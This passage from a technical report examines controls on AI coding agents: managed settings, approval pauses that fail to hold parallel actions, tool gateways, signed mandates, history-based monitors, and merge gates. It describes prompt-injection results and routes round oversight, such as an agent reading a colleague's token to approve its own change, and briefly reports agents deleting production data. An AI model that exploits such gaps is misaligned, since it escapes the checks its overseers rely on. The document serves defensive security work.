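The last row matters most for bypass risk because an administrator may believe a rule is in force everywhere while a laptop with a poor connection runs Codex without its cloud policy. The company could reduce this risk by also installing the policy as a file on each machine, since Codex reads both.

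The vendors themselves describe limits to these locks. Anthropic's *Managed settings* notes that a developer with administrator rights on a machine can edit its policy file, so some companies' device-management software reinstalls the file on a schedule. Developers can also add their own entries to some lists of permitted actions unless the administrator sets a separate lock. Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers don't read the file on the developer's machine, so they need a policy from Anthropic's console.

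Copilot has a similar division. In the cloud it can run either in GitHub's sandboxes or on GitHub Actions, an older automation service, and GitHub says managed settings cover the two differently. When the developer at the booking company assigned a bug report to Copilot, the task went to GitHub Actions, because assigned issues can run only there.

### The cost of many vendors

Suppose the booking company wants five rules: no reading of credential files, approval before deletions, no working without approvals, a list of permitted network addresses, and a list of approved MCP servers. With Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, that makes 15 settings. *n* agents and *m* rules need up to *n* × *m* settings, so each new rule can add *n* more and each new agent can add *m*. With a shared decision point, the company would write *m* rules once and make *n* connections, so six agents and ten rules would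 need 16 pieces of configuration rather than up to 60.

Even *n* × *m* can be too low, because one product may behave like several. Snowflake, a data company, sells a coding agent called CoCo as a desktop app and as a command-line program. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* says that the two share a settings file, but the setting that forces the sandbox on has no effect in the desktop app. A company using both would have to find another way to require the sandbox in the desktop app.

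Keeping the settings aligned may be harder than writing them, because the products resolve conflicts differently. Suppose an administrator sends one policy from each vendor's console and another through the company's device-management software:

- Claude Code by default follows the console's policy for most settings and ignores the other one, even where the console's policy leaves a setting blank.
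- Codex also gives priority to the console's policy, but fills any blanks from the other.
- Copilot in VS Code gives priority to device management for most settings, as Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains, and combines permission rules in the most restrictive way.

Products can combine lists of allowed commands in opposite ways. If the administrator chooses to merge policies, Claude Code permits every command on either list, while Copilot permits only commands on both. A team that copies the same two lists into both products will therefore give Claude Code more freedom than Copilot.

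An unmanaged agent has none of these settings. GitHub's *Configure enterprise managed settings* says the policy file doesn't restrict machines that don't receive it, and Anthropic says its managed settings apply only to Claude Code. If a developer at the booking company installs a fourth agent, it could follow none of the five rules even if all 15 settings are correct. GitHub (2026) tells customers that their governance is "only as strong as its least-covered surface", which is also true when the agents come from different vendors.

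### Approvals and stop commands that arrive too late

Many of these settings lead to a request for approval, which only helps if the action waits for the answer. In *Stop Means Stop*, Sajjad Khan tested whether actions wait in six open-source agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. The tests used small fixed programs with no language model, so any failure came from the framework itself.

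| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats after the pause | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
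| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action had the same fault, which is that they let other actions from the same step run while one waits for approval. Suppose an agent decides in one step to delete a booking, which needs approval, and to email the customer that the booking has been deleted. The framework pauses the deletion but still sends the email, so the customer has already been misinformed if the developer rejects the deletion. This test did not apply to CrewAI, which asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

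The failures after cancellation depended on how a tool was running. In the Python frameworks, they affected tools on a separate worker thread, which kept running after the framework had reported that the run was over. Some results in the table show that these failures are avoidable. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for instance, does not allow a time limit on a kind of tool that it cannot interrupt.

Khan then connected live language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had tended to produce parallel actions. The program put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The consequential action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent. This happened in 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for a DeepSeek model. The counts differed because some models proposed the actions together more often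 than others; whenever a model did, the framework let the consequential action through.

The position of the approval is therefore critical. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in the same step as the pause for approval took effect before anyone had decided. None of the 363 actions that came after the pause on the same path did. Programmers can avoid the fault in LangGraph by putting every consequential action after the approval rather than in parallel with it, though fewer actions can then run at once.

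The 18 per cent doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an independent benchmark, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 batches in which it proposed any. On five tasks that Khan wrote to require two consequential actions each, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. Companies now use newer models, so current rates may differ, but the framework results don't depend on the model. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures, but none described an action that ran while an approval was pending.

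Some models were cautious even without a control. In 20 of 100 runs of one cancellation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the details and then replied without calling the consequential tool. Khan treats this as a useful habit rather than a stop function, because nothing guarantees the model will repeat it. The tests did not include Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, so the booking company would have to check their approval functions itself.

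Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a program separate from the framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the action to SoundGate and carries it out only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate holds an action until someone decides on it, and keeps refusing it after a rejection. It also refuses repeats of actions it has already released and any further actions from a cancelled run. If SoundGate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the action.

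With SoundGate in place, the action did not get through in any of the 1,200 live runs, and SoundGate blocked the faults Khan had found in all six frameworks. It doesn't seem to obstruct legitimate work much. In 20 τ-bench episodes, it released all 20 changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of about a millisecond. However, an automatic approver answered at once in these episodes, and a person would take longer.

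Forgetting to wrap a tool would still leave a gap. Khan closed this gap for network traffic with Linux controls that let a tool connect only to SoundGate, so a forgotten wrapper causes a visible error. Writes to shared files, messages between programs on the same machine and shared memory need further restrictions, which Khan also tested only on Linux.

SoundGate has other limits even when every tool has a wrapper. It cannot recall an action after releasing it. If a payment service first reserves money and later collects it, rejecting the collection leaves the reservation in place. SoundGate is also designed for actions that change something, so an agent can keep reading customer records while a deletion waits for approval. It doesn't judge the action itself, so if a person approves a refund prompted by an attacker's hidden instruction, SoundGate releases it.

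## Controls at tools and at the resources they reach

A tool gateway checks calls on the path between agents and tools, so the booking company doesn't have to repeat a rule in every vendor's settings. The database behind the tools can also refuse requests, including those from people and scripts. But a request that reaches the database may no longer show which agent sent it or for whom.

### One call through a tool gateway

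Suppose Codex has found three duplicate bookings and calls a tool named "delete bookings", with the three booking numbers as arguments. A gateway could handle the call in five steps:

1. It authenticates the agent. Codex presents a short-lived token that names both Codex and the developer it is working for. The gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time and intended recipient. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026) tells servers to accept only tokens issued specifically for them, so a token for the gateway should not work anywhere else.
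2. It reads the arguments. The tool's name is the same whether Codex wants to delete three bookings or 3,000.
3. It asks the decision point, then lets the call continue, refuses it, or holds it until a colleague approves.
4. It records the decision, along with the rule behind it and the names of the agent and the developer.
5. It forwards an allowed call with a separate credential that covers only this operation.

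The last step follows guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) says gateways should never pass an agent's original token to the systems behind them. Otherwise, whoever runs one of those systems could reuse the token.

A gateway can also add information before a policy decision and filter the tool's response afterwards. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how Amazon's gateway product does this. Custom code first replaces the caller's token with credentials limited to one customer organisation and adds further context. The policy engine then evaluates the altered request, and after the tool has run, more custom code filters the response. The policy engine can therefore use information that the custom code added, even if that information is wrong.

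### What the database can check

In the inventory of 12 routes, the gateway was on only one of the four routes to production data. All four, including the engineer's console and the shell with a stored credential, end at the database. Adding permission checks at the database would raise the company's coverage from 10 routes to 11, leaving only the administrator's direct push to the shared branch uncovered.

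The database also receives the command that will run. If the "delete bookings" tool has a bug, the gateway might approve a request to delete three bookings while the database receives a command to delete the customer's whole history. A limit on what the tool's account may delete could still stop that command.

The database's check is weak because it may identify only the holder of the credential. An MCP server usually keeps the database credential and uses it for every agent that calls. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, point out that the systems behind the server then authorise requests by the server's identity alone. Many servers also store an approval after its first use, so a different agent or script can later call the server under the same approval.

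Huang and colleagues built a program that traces the code from an incoming tool call to a sensitive operation and looks for a check on the caller. It also runs some calls to see whether they succeed under an old approval. Of 6,137 MCP servers, 2,846 (46.4 per cent) had authorisation that was missing or was insecurely stored or reused. These are weaknesses in code rather than attacks, and a server that only one agent on one laptop can reach is less exposed than one on a network.

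How much the database can enforce also depends on its permission system. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident*, a guide to the hosted database Prisma Postgres, that anyone with the connection string can read and write everything, because nobody can limit the string's access to certain tables or make it read-only. Many other databases let an administrator create narrower accounts. The booking company could give separate accounts to the gateway, to each engineer and to the system that installs migrations. The database could then tell these account holders apart, but it still couldn't distinguish the individual agents behind the gateway.

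Some resources can check much more. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an agent that processes invoices and calls a payment service. The service accepts a payment only if the agent has the invoice role, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. It can apply this rule because the request includes the agent's and the user's identities and the payment details. The Coalition therefore wants checks at every step of the path and at the final resource, as well as at the gateway.

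### Making the gateway compulsory

Installing a gateway does not make agents use it. Son notes that the MCP specification does not require the software running an agent to make a safety check before calling a tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its gateway blocks every call that no policy permits, but this applies only to tool calls that go through it.

A credential broker holds the database password so that the agent doesn't have it, and a script cannot use it to bypass the gateway. The broker gives the gateway a credential that lasts a few minutes and covers one kind of operation. The agent holds only its token for the gateway. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token, which could delete the storage volume, in a broker, the agent would not have found it on the machine.

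The database must also refuse callers that obtain a credential some other way. Mutual TLS requires both the client and the server to prove their identities with certificates, whereas an ordinary encrypted web connection requires this only of the server. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) uses mutual TLS in its design for a proxy that enforces signed permissions. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so agents cannot connect to them directly.

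For the booking company, this means giving the gateway a certificate, configuring the database to accept only the gateway and named accounts for engineers and migrations, and replacing the old password. Datta warns that creating a new connection string for Prisma Postgres leaves the old one working, so the company should try the old password from a laptop to confirm that it fails.

Even then, only callers without their own account must go through the gateway. If Codex runs on an engineer's laptop and can read the engineer's database password, it can log in as the engineer. The company still needs either the sandbox to keep that password from the agent or a login method that requires the engineer to be present.

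### Hiding a tool and denying a call

A gateway can leave a tool off the list an agent receives, refuse calls to it, or both. Only the refusal is an access control, because an agent can call a tool by name without having seen it on the list.

OSV's *CVE-2026-46519*, a public vulnerability record, describes a flaw in a server that manages Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's software. The server had three settings meant to restrict agents to certain tools, such as read-only ones. Before version 3.6.0, these settings removed other tools from the list but did not block calls to them.

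An agent that is allowed to list a tool may still be denied a particular call to it. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, the policy engine doesn't evaluate a call's arguments when an agent lists its tools, because there are no arguments yet. According to the same document, policies cover only MCP tools, and the gateway always allows prompts and resources. In MCP, a resource is data that a server offers for reading. If the booking company published its customer table as a resource rather than through a tool, the policy would not apply to an agent reading it.

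Hiding tools from an agent has a security benefit, because the agent cannot follow malicious text that it never reads. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four gateways that show the agent every tool with three that make it search for the tools it needs. It tested attacks that hid instructions in the tools or in the data they returned. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, the attacks succeeded in 47 per cent of tasks through the gateways that showed every tool and 31 per cent through those that required a search. Agents completed about the same share of ordinary tasks with both types, 87 and 85 per cent respectively.

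Almost all of the difference came from instructions hidden in tools. When the instructions were in returned data, such as a customer's booking note, the two types differed by no more than about three percentage points. With the weaker GPT-5.1, attacks through the search gateways succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, but the agents also failed more than half of their ordinary tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate to the agents' inability to use the gateways, not to better protection. They ran each configuration once, so small differences between individual gateways may be due to chance.

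### Signed mandates

A gateway needs a precise statement of what each agent may do. In Mandato, this is a mandate, a document that a person or organisation signs digitally. It names the signer and the agent, sets a period of validity and any conditions, and says whether the agent may delegate. It also contains a set of grants, each with four parts:

- the tool
- constraints on the arguments, such as a numeric range or a list of accepted values
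- an oversight class, which is "auto", "confirm" or "forbid"
- an optional quota, such as a total payment amount

A developer at the booking company could sign a mandate that lets Codex delete up to 20 bookings today, only with the reason "duplicate" and only after a person confirms each call. The proxy decides whether to allow each call without using a language model. It verifies the signature and looks for a grant whose tool, constraints and quota all fit. It permits the call if a fitting grant is marked "auto", sends it to a person if one is marked "confirm", and otherwise refuses it.

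Read from top to bottom, the published decision rule permits a call if any matching grant is set to "auto", even if another is set to "confirm" or "forbid". A company that adopted the design would need to prevent such overlaps or apply the stricter grant.

Mandato also cannot check whether an argument is true. If Codex gives "duplicate" as the reason for a booking that is not a duplicate, the call still satisfies the constraint. Racioppi acknowledges that constraints limit an agent's authority but not its judgement, and that a hijacked agent could use everything its mandate grants. Small quotas and short validity periods limit the damage.

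Racioppi was still building Mandato and reports no measurements, so for now it is evidence that such a design is possible, but not that it is fast or reliable. Racioppi does commit to two targets. In 95 per cent of automatic decisions, the added delay should be no more than 5 per cent of a tool's median running time, and every call that reaches a tool server should have a log record, even when the proxy restarts.

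### Leaks made of permitted steps

Mandates and most gateway rules check one call at a time, apart from running totals such as quotas. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which checking single calls is not enough. An accounting agent reads payroll data as part of its job, a finance agent uses the result in a budget report, and a sales agent then emails the report to a customer. The gateway can detect the leak only if it keeps a record that the payroll data was read, as in Zhu and Wang's scenarios of confidential material leaving through a second interface.

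Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, established what such a memory makes possible. The paper considers monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule, but have no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead. Let a run be a sequence of steps, and let *p* be the test that decides whether a run is acceptable. A monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

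- The rule applies *p* to each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- If the beginning of a run fails *p*, every continuation of it fails too, so later steps cannot make up for a violation.
- If a run fails *p*, it already fails after some finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which require that a specified bad thing never happens. Access control qualifies because a monitor can see a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. So does a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Schneider's monitor for this rule has two states: it allows everything until the program reads a file, then refuses all sending. Basin and colleagues (2012) confirm that access rules based on a program's history are also safety properties. They distinguish actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. This distinction matters for a vendor-hosted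 agent if the company receives its logs but cannot stop it.

A monitor cannot enforce a rule that forbids exactly those messages that leak information. A budget report reveals salaries if it would have been different had the salaries been different, but the monitor has only the one report and cannot make that comparison. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every outgoing message after an agent reads payroll data. That stops the leak but also blocks harmless reports.

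Even when the three conditions are met, a monitor can enforce a rule only if it is tamper-proof and receives every relevant step, as both Schneider and Anderson require. A rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### Rules over a history of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor with this kind of memory. Code added to the agent's software reports each message, tool call and result to FORGE, which arranges them in a graph with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates the company's rules against the part of the graph that leads to that action.

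The rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. One rule denies an action if it sends something outside the organisation and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Under further rules, an event depends on secret data if it contains such data or follows from another event that depends on it. The chain of events can be any length and can pass from one agent to another. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the action is denied.

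Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The agent used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Every configuration in the table repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
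| With a list of permitted tools chosen by a model | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| With FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% |

FORGE stopped most attacks, but it also made the agent fail about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would otherwise have completed. With the simpler tool list, the agent failed fewer of these tasks, but slightly more attacks succeeded. Some of the attacks counted as successful against FORGE were attempts it had blocked. Excluding those, the attack success rate was 0.2 per cent. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

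Strict rules do not always make an agent less useful. On an airline customer service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate of three newer models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. The rules described the airline's procedures, such as when a customer may cancel, and FORGE gave a reason with each refusal so the agent could correct its mistake. In a medical research system with several agents, FORGE prevented all unauthorised access to a US drug database, compared with 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials without it.

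FORGE's formal guarantee assumes that FORGE intercepts every relevant action, that the recorded facts are correct, and that the policy expresses what the organisation wants. The first assumption may be the hardest to meet for coding agents. Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE does not cover network traffic that avoids the code libraries they modified, so a script that opens its own connection is outside the guarantee unless another control blocks it.

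### One check for mixed agents

Chen and colleagues designed OpenAgentFlow for organisations whose agents come from different developers and act through different interfaces. It converts each pending action, whether a mouse click, an API request or a tool call, into a standard record of the session, agent, interface, action type, target and content. One enforcement point then checks all the records, and its rules and history are stored outside the agents.

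The check has up to four stages. The system first applies explicit rules, such as a ban on a certain agent using a certain tool. It then searches the content for values it recorded earlier in the session. For example, if one agent looked up a phone number in the contacts list, the system can recognise that number in another agent's email without relying on either agent to report its source. A semantic check then examines actions the rules have not settled, and a language model decides the remaining cases and any that a rule has marked for review.

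OpenAgentFlow decided 282 of 300 test cases correctly (94 per cent) on a set that Chen and colleagues prepared. It allowed 8 harmful actions and blocked 10 harmless ones. Many of these errors involved disguised sensitive values, or harmless numbers that looked like protected ones. An existing monitor, AgentSpec, got 279 cases right when the researchers gave it the session's history. On this test, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a shared history rather than from anything particular to OpenAgentFlow.

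The results on a public benchmark are stronger evidence, since other researchers wrote the cases. The benchmark has 1,220 pending actions taken from AgentDojo, each with the user's request and the preceding steps. OpenAgentFlow judged 97.62 per cent of them correctly. It missed 12 of the 352 unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 17 of the 868 safe ones (1.96 per cent). When the same language model judged every action without the earlier stages, it was correct in 91.48 per cent of cases and wrongly intervened in 11.41 per cent of the safe ones. The earlier stages therefore helped, and only 41 per cent of the actions reached the model for a final decision.

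If the booking company's agents made 10,000 safe calls a day and the benchmark's rate applied, the gateway would wrongly interfere with nearly 200 of them. The rate could be lower in routine work that the company's rules already describe.

Leaks that pass through several agents motivated the design, but the evidence on them is much more limited. Chen and colleagues tested three chains with 14 stages in all, and the system blocked the unsafe reuse of data and allowed the safe chain. Matching values should also work better for copied numbers than for paraphrases. A sentence saying that managers earn twice as much as engineers may reveal payroll data without repeating a figure. FORGE would treat that sentence as dependent on the payroll data because the agent had read the data, but it would also block many harmless sentences for the same reason.

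Like FORGE, OpenAgentFlow gives no guarantee for actions that bypass the software it has modified. It blocked 95.35 per cent of attacks in the controlled cases and 82.5 per cent in tests on an emulated Android phone, which covered live screen actions as well as tool calls.

### When the gateway fails or an attacker takes it over

A shared gateway is the kind of common mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, and its outages add to those of the systems behind it. If a database and its gateway each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, agents that need both have access 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8 per cent, of the time. Their expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year to more than 17.

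Running several copies of the gateway reduces this risk. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a production gateway at a major cloud provider that synchronises session state across its copies, so any copy can handle the next call. Copies do not help if they all depend on a single decision point and it fails, or if an administrator sends them all the same faulty rule.

The company must also decide what happens during an outage. The Coalition for Secure AI says gateways for highly capable agents must fail closed, with a planned fallback such as halting the agent or returning to human approval. Out-of-date information can have the same effect as an outage. Mandato's proxy refuses calls when its list of revoked mandates is older than a set limit, because it might otherwise accept a withdrawn permission. Failing closed is easier to accept if engineers can still repair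 bookings through their own database accounts. If they can't, someone will probably keep a spare password for emergencies, which reopens a route around the gateway.

Delay is a smaller problem for rule-based checks. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. OpenAgentFlow's explicit rules and its search for recorded values each took less than half a millisecond in 99 per cent of cases. Refusals add more time because the agent has to try again. In the medical system, FORGE raised the average task time from 59 to 67 seconds. Delay also depends on the gateway's design. Zheng and colleagues found that calls took about 0.6 seconds on average through the gateways that listed every tool, but between 2.6 and 5.4 seconds through one search gateway that returned long lists.

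A gateway with access to every system is also an attractive target. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) describes a flaw in an open-source MCP gateway that let some requests skip the gateway's own session check. The broker's store of keys carries a similar risk. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway, the company that had hosted PocketOS's database, and decrypted stored customer settings. Such settings often contain database passwords and cloud keys, according to Datta. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack affected about 100,000 workspaces, or at most 1.85 per cent. Railway paused builds and deployments while it recovered. Encryption did not protect the stored values once the attackers had reached the systems that could decrypt them.

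Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can use later, but the broker still needs lasting authority to issue them. The company can divide that authority, for example with separate brokers for customer data and code, and keep the database's own restrictions in place behind the gateway. Schneider showed that when several monitors work together, a program must satisfy the rules of all of them, so a second check never weakens the first. If the gateway's database account has no permission to drop tables, an attacker who takes over the gateway cannot use that account to drop them. The attacker could still delete individual bookings, because the account needs that permission for its ordinary work.

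## Controls at merge

With permission checks at the database, the only one of the booking company's 12 routes that still has no enforcement point is an administrator's direct push to the shared branch, the copy of the code from which the company builds its product. The merge gate can cover that route too, because GitHub stores the branch and handles every write to it, so it can reject a direct push as well as a pull request.

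### What a change has to pass

An administrator creates the gate by protecting the branch. Protection on its own only stops people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. The company has to switch on everything else, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. Suppose Claude has fixed the bug behind the duplicate bookings, and the fix includes a migration. With the main options on, the fix would go through five steps:

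1. Claude opens a pull request, because GitHub now rejects attempts to push straight to the branch.
2. GitHub waits for the required status checks, which are automated tests and scans that report a result for each change.
3. Reviewers read the change and approve it. The company decides how many approvals it wants, and can insist on one from a code owner, the person or team responsible for certain files. Here the data team would have to approve the migration.
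4. GitHub verifies that each commit, or saved set of changes, carries a valid digital signature.
5. The change joins a merge queue. GitHub tests it again on top of the latest shared code and the changes ahead of it in the queue, then merges it. This catches changes that work separately but break each other.

Some of these options have gaps. Claude could push more commits after the data team has approved, unless the administrator has set GitHub to dismiss approvals when the change no longer matches what the reviewer saw. GitHub also treats a skipped check as a pass. Anyone with write access, possibly including an agent, can report a check's result, but the administrator can prevent false reports by accepting results only from a named app.

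The code-scanning rule in rulesets, GitHub's alternative to the older branch protection rules, is stricter and fails closed. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, it blocks a merge if the scan finds a sufficiently severe problem, has not finished, or isn't set up.

### Who may approve an agent's change

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But when Copilot opens one, the author on record is Copilot's account, so that rule alone would let the developer who assigned the task approve it as an independent reviewer. In repositories that require approvals, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval, and someone else must approve the pull request, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

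Other agents may open pull requests from different kinds of accounts. The ordinary ban on self-approval is enough when an agent uses the developer's own account, but if it uses a bot account, the developer could again count as an independent reviewer. GitHub states the special rule for Copilot and applies Copilot's protections to Claude and Codex when they run on its service. A company that uses any other vendor's bot account should test whether the developer using the agent can approve its changes.

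The question matters in practice because often only the developer who invoked an agent examines its changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this was true of 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests in public repositories. The comparable figure for pull requests by people was 21.5 per cent.

Software can now approve changes too. Copilot's reviews are comments by default, but since September 2026 administrators have been able to count its approvals towards the required number and choose which files it may approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) mentions no exception for changes that Copilot's own agent wrote. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to that agent's pull requests. A company that turns on approvals should therefore check whether Copilot can give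 a required approval to a change it wrote itself.

Another weakness of Copilot's reviews is that a pull request can change the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. Copilot takes its instructions from files in the repository, such as AGENTS.md, and GitHub says it reads the version in the proposed change rather than the one already in the shared branch. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them. If Copilot is allowed to approve changes, the company should require a person's approval for every change to an instruction file.

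GitHub applies approval rules to accounts and can't verify who is using an account. If Codex can read a colleague's GitHub token on a laptop, it may be able to approve a change as that colleague. The sandbox and the credential broker therefore protect the merge gate as well as the database.

### Who can skip the gate

Branch protection rules don't apply to repository administrators unless the company turns on the setting that disallows bypassing. With that setting on, all 12 routes have an enforcement point. An administrator can still edit a rule, push a change and then restore the rule, so the inventory should list editing the rules as a separate route.

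A ruleset's bypass list can contain roles, teams and apps. Since May 2026 it can also contain individual users. GitHub (2026) presents this as a convenience for companies that had been creating a team just to exempt one person or service account.

The type of bypass affects how easily the company can notice its use. An ordinary bypass requires a deliberate step and shows up prominently in the audit log. An account marked "exempt" skips every rule silently, according to GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025), which recommends this type for trusted automation that makes many changes. The booking company's update bot fits that description. If the company exempts it, anyone who steals the bot's credential can change the product without a test, a reviewer or an alert. Letting the bot's changes merge automatically once they pass the tests would save nearly as much time and keep the tests mandatory.

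### One rule for every author, applied late

The merge gate checks the proposed change, so the same rule applies whether Claude, Codex, the update bot or an engineer wrote it. Enforcing five rules in the three agents' own software took 15 settings. At the gate, requiring the data team to approve migrations takes one setting, which also covers a fourth agent that a developer installed without telling anyone.

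GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) says that code from Claude and Codex now gets the same automatic checks as Copilot's code, for vulnerabilities, unsafe libraries and exposed passwords. These checks cover only agents working within GitHub, so code that Codex writes on a laptop gets them only if a branch rule requires them.

But the merge gate controls only code submitted for merging. Data leaves the booking company by four routes, none of which passes through the gate. Codex's repair script deleted bookings without ever appearing in a pull request, and PocketOS lost its database through a direct call that also involved no merge. Even when an agent opens a pull request, it has already read files and run commands to write it. The gate also doesn't stop a build from downloading a tampered package after the merge.

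Proposed code may also run before anyone approves it, because the tests have to execute it. On GitHub, the workflows that run tests can have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they don't start on Copilot's changes until a person has looked at the changes and clicked a button. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), the wait slows testing, so administrators can now remove it. A company that does so should keep secrets out of those workflows, since a malicious test could send the secrets to an outside address before anyone reviews the pull request.

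### How agents' pull requests fare

Much of the research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened in public GitHub repositories. The first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535 pull requests from 61,453 repositories. By February 2026, the expanded version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) had 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. The pull requests mostly date from 2025, so studies based on them describe older models than those now in use.

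Whether reviewers accept agents' changes less often than people's depends on the comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that configures servers and networks, found that 78.9 per cent of people's pull requests were merged, against 87.4 per cent of those from agents whose involvement nobody had disclosed. Within the same repository, however, the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower. Their overall rate was probably higher because they worked more in repositories that merge almost everything. Earlier work summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) also found that reviewers accepted agents' changes less often than people's within the same popular repositories, and Claude Code's changes less often than the same developers' own.

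A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. In that earlier work, common reasons for rejection included reviewers abandoning the pull request, another pull request duplicating it, and builds or tests failing.

Results on review time also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests in public repositories merged several times faster than people's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company, where changes the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The company's figure is probably the better guide for a business that requires independent review, because public projects can merge quickly by skipping review.

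The best evidence on defects comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026). They looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged change within 30 days. A candidate had to be labelled as a fix and edit at least one of the same files, and a language model then judged whether it corrected the earlier change. The researchers checked a sample of the model's positive judgements and found that 90 per cent were right.

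In the first month, fixes followed 3.68 per cent of agents' merged changes and 2.34 per cent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, though the size of the difference is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The method misses faults that nobody had noticed by then, which may include the most serious security holes.

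FrontierCode tests newer models more directly by grading changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argued that correct code had become the minimum and that benchmarks should measure quality. In version 1.1, an agent works alone on a real issue from an open-source project. Hidden tests and a maintainer's marking scheme assess whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

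Cognition released the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic the following month, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score of the models compared, at 49.1 per cent. The benchmark uses hard issues, so agents should do better on routine changes at the booking company. The score is still a reason to keep a reviewer for difficult changes, including those that pass their tests.

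### Do reviewers keep paying attention?

A required approval is useful only if the reviewer reads the change carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71 per cent of agents' pull requests got some kind of review, but other agents did 58 per cent of those reviews without human help. People therefore took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of all agents' pull requests. This seems to reflect usual practice in these repositories rather than a response to agents, since people took part in reviewing only 31 per cent of the human pull requests there.

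Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule that out. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person.

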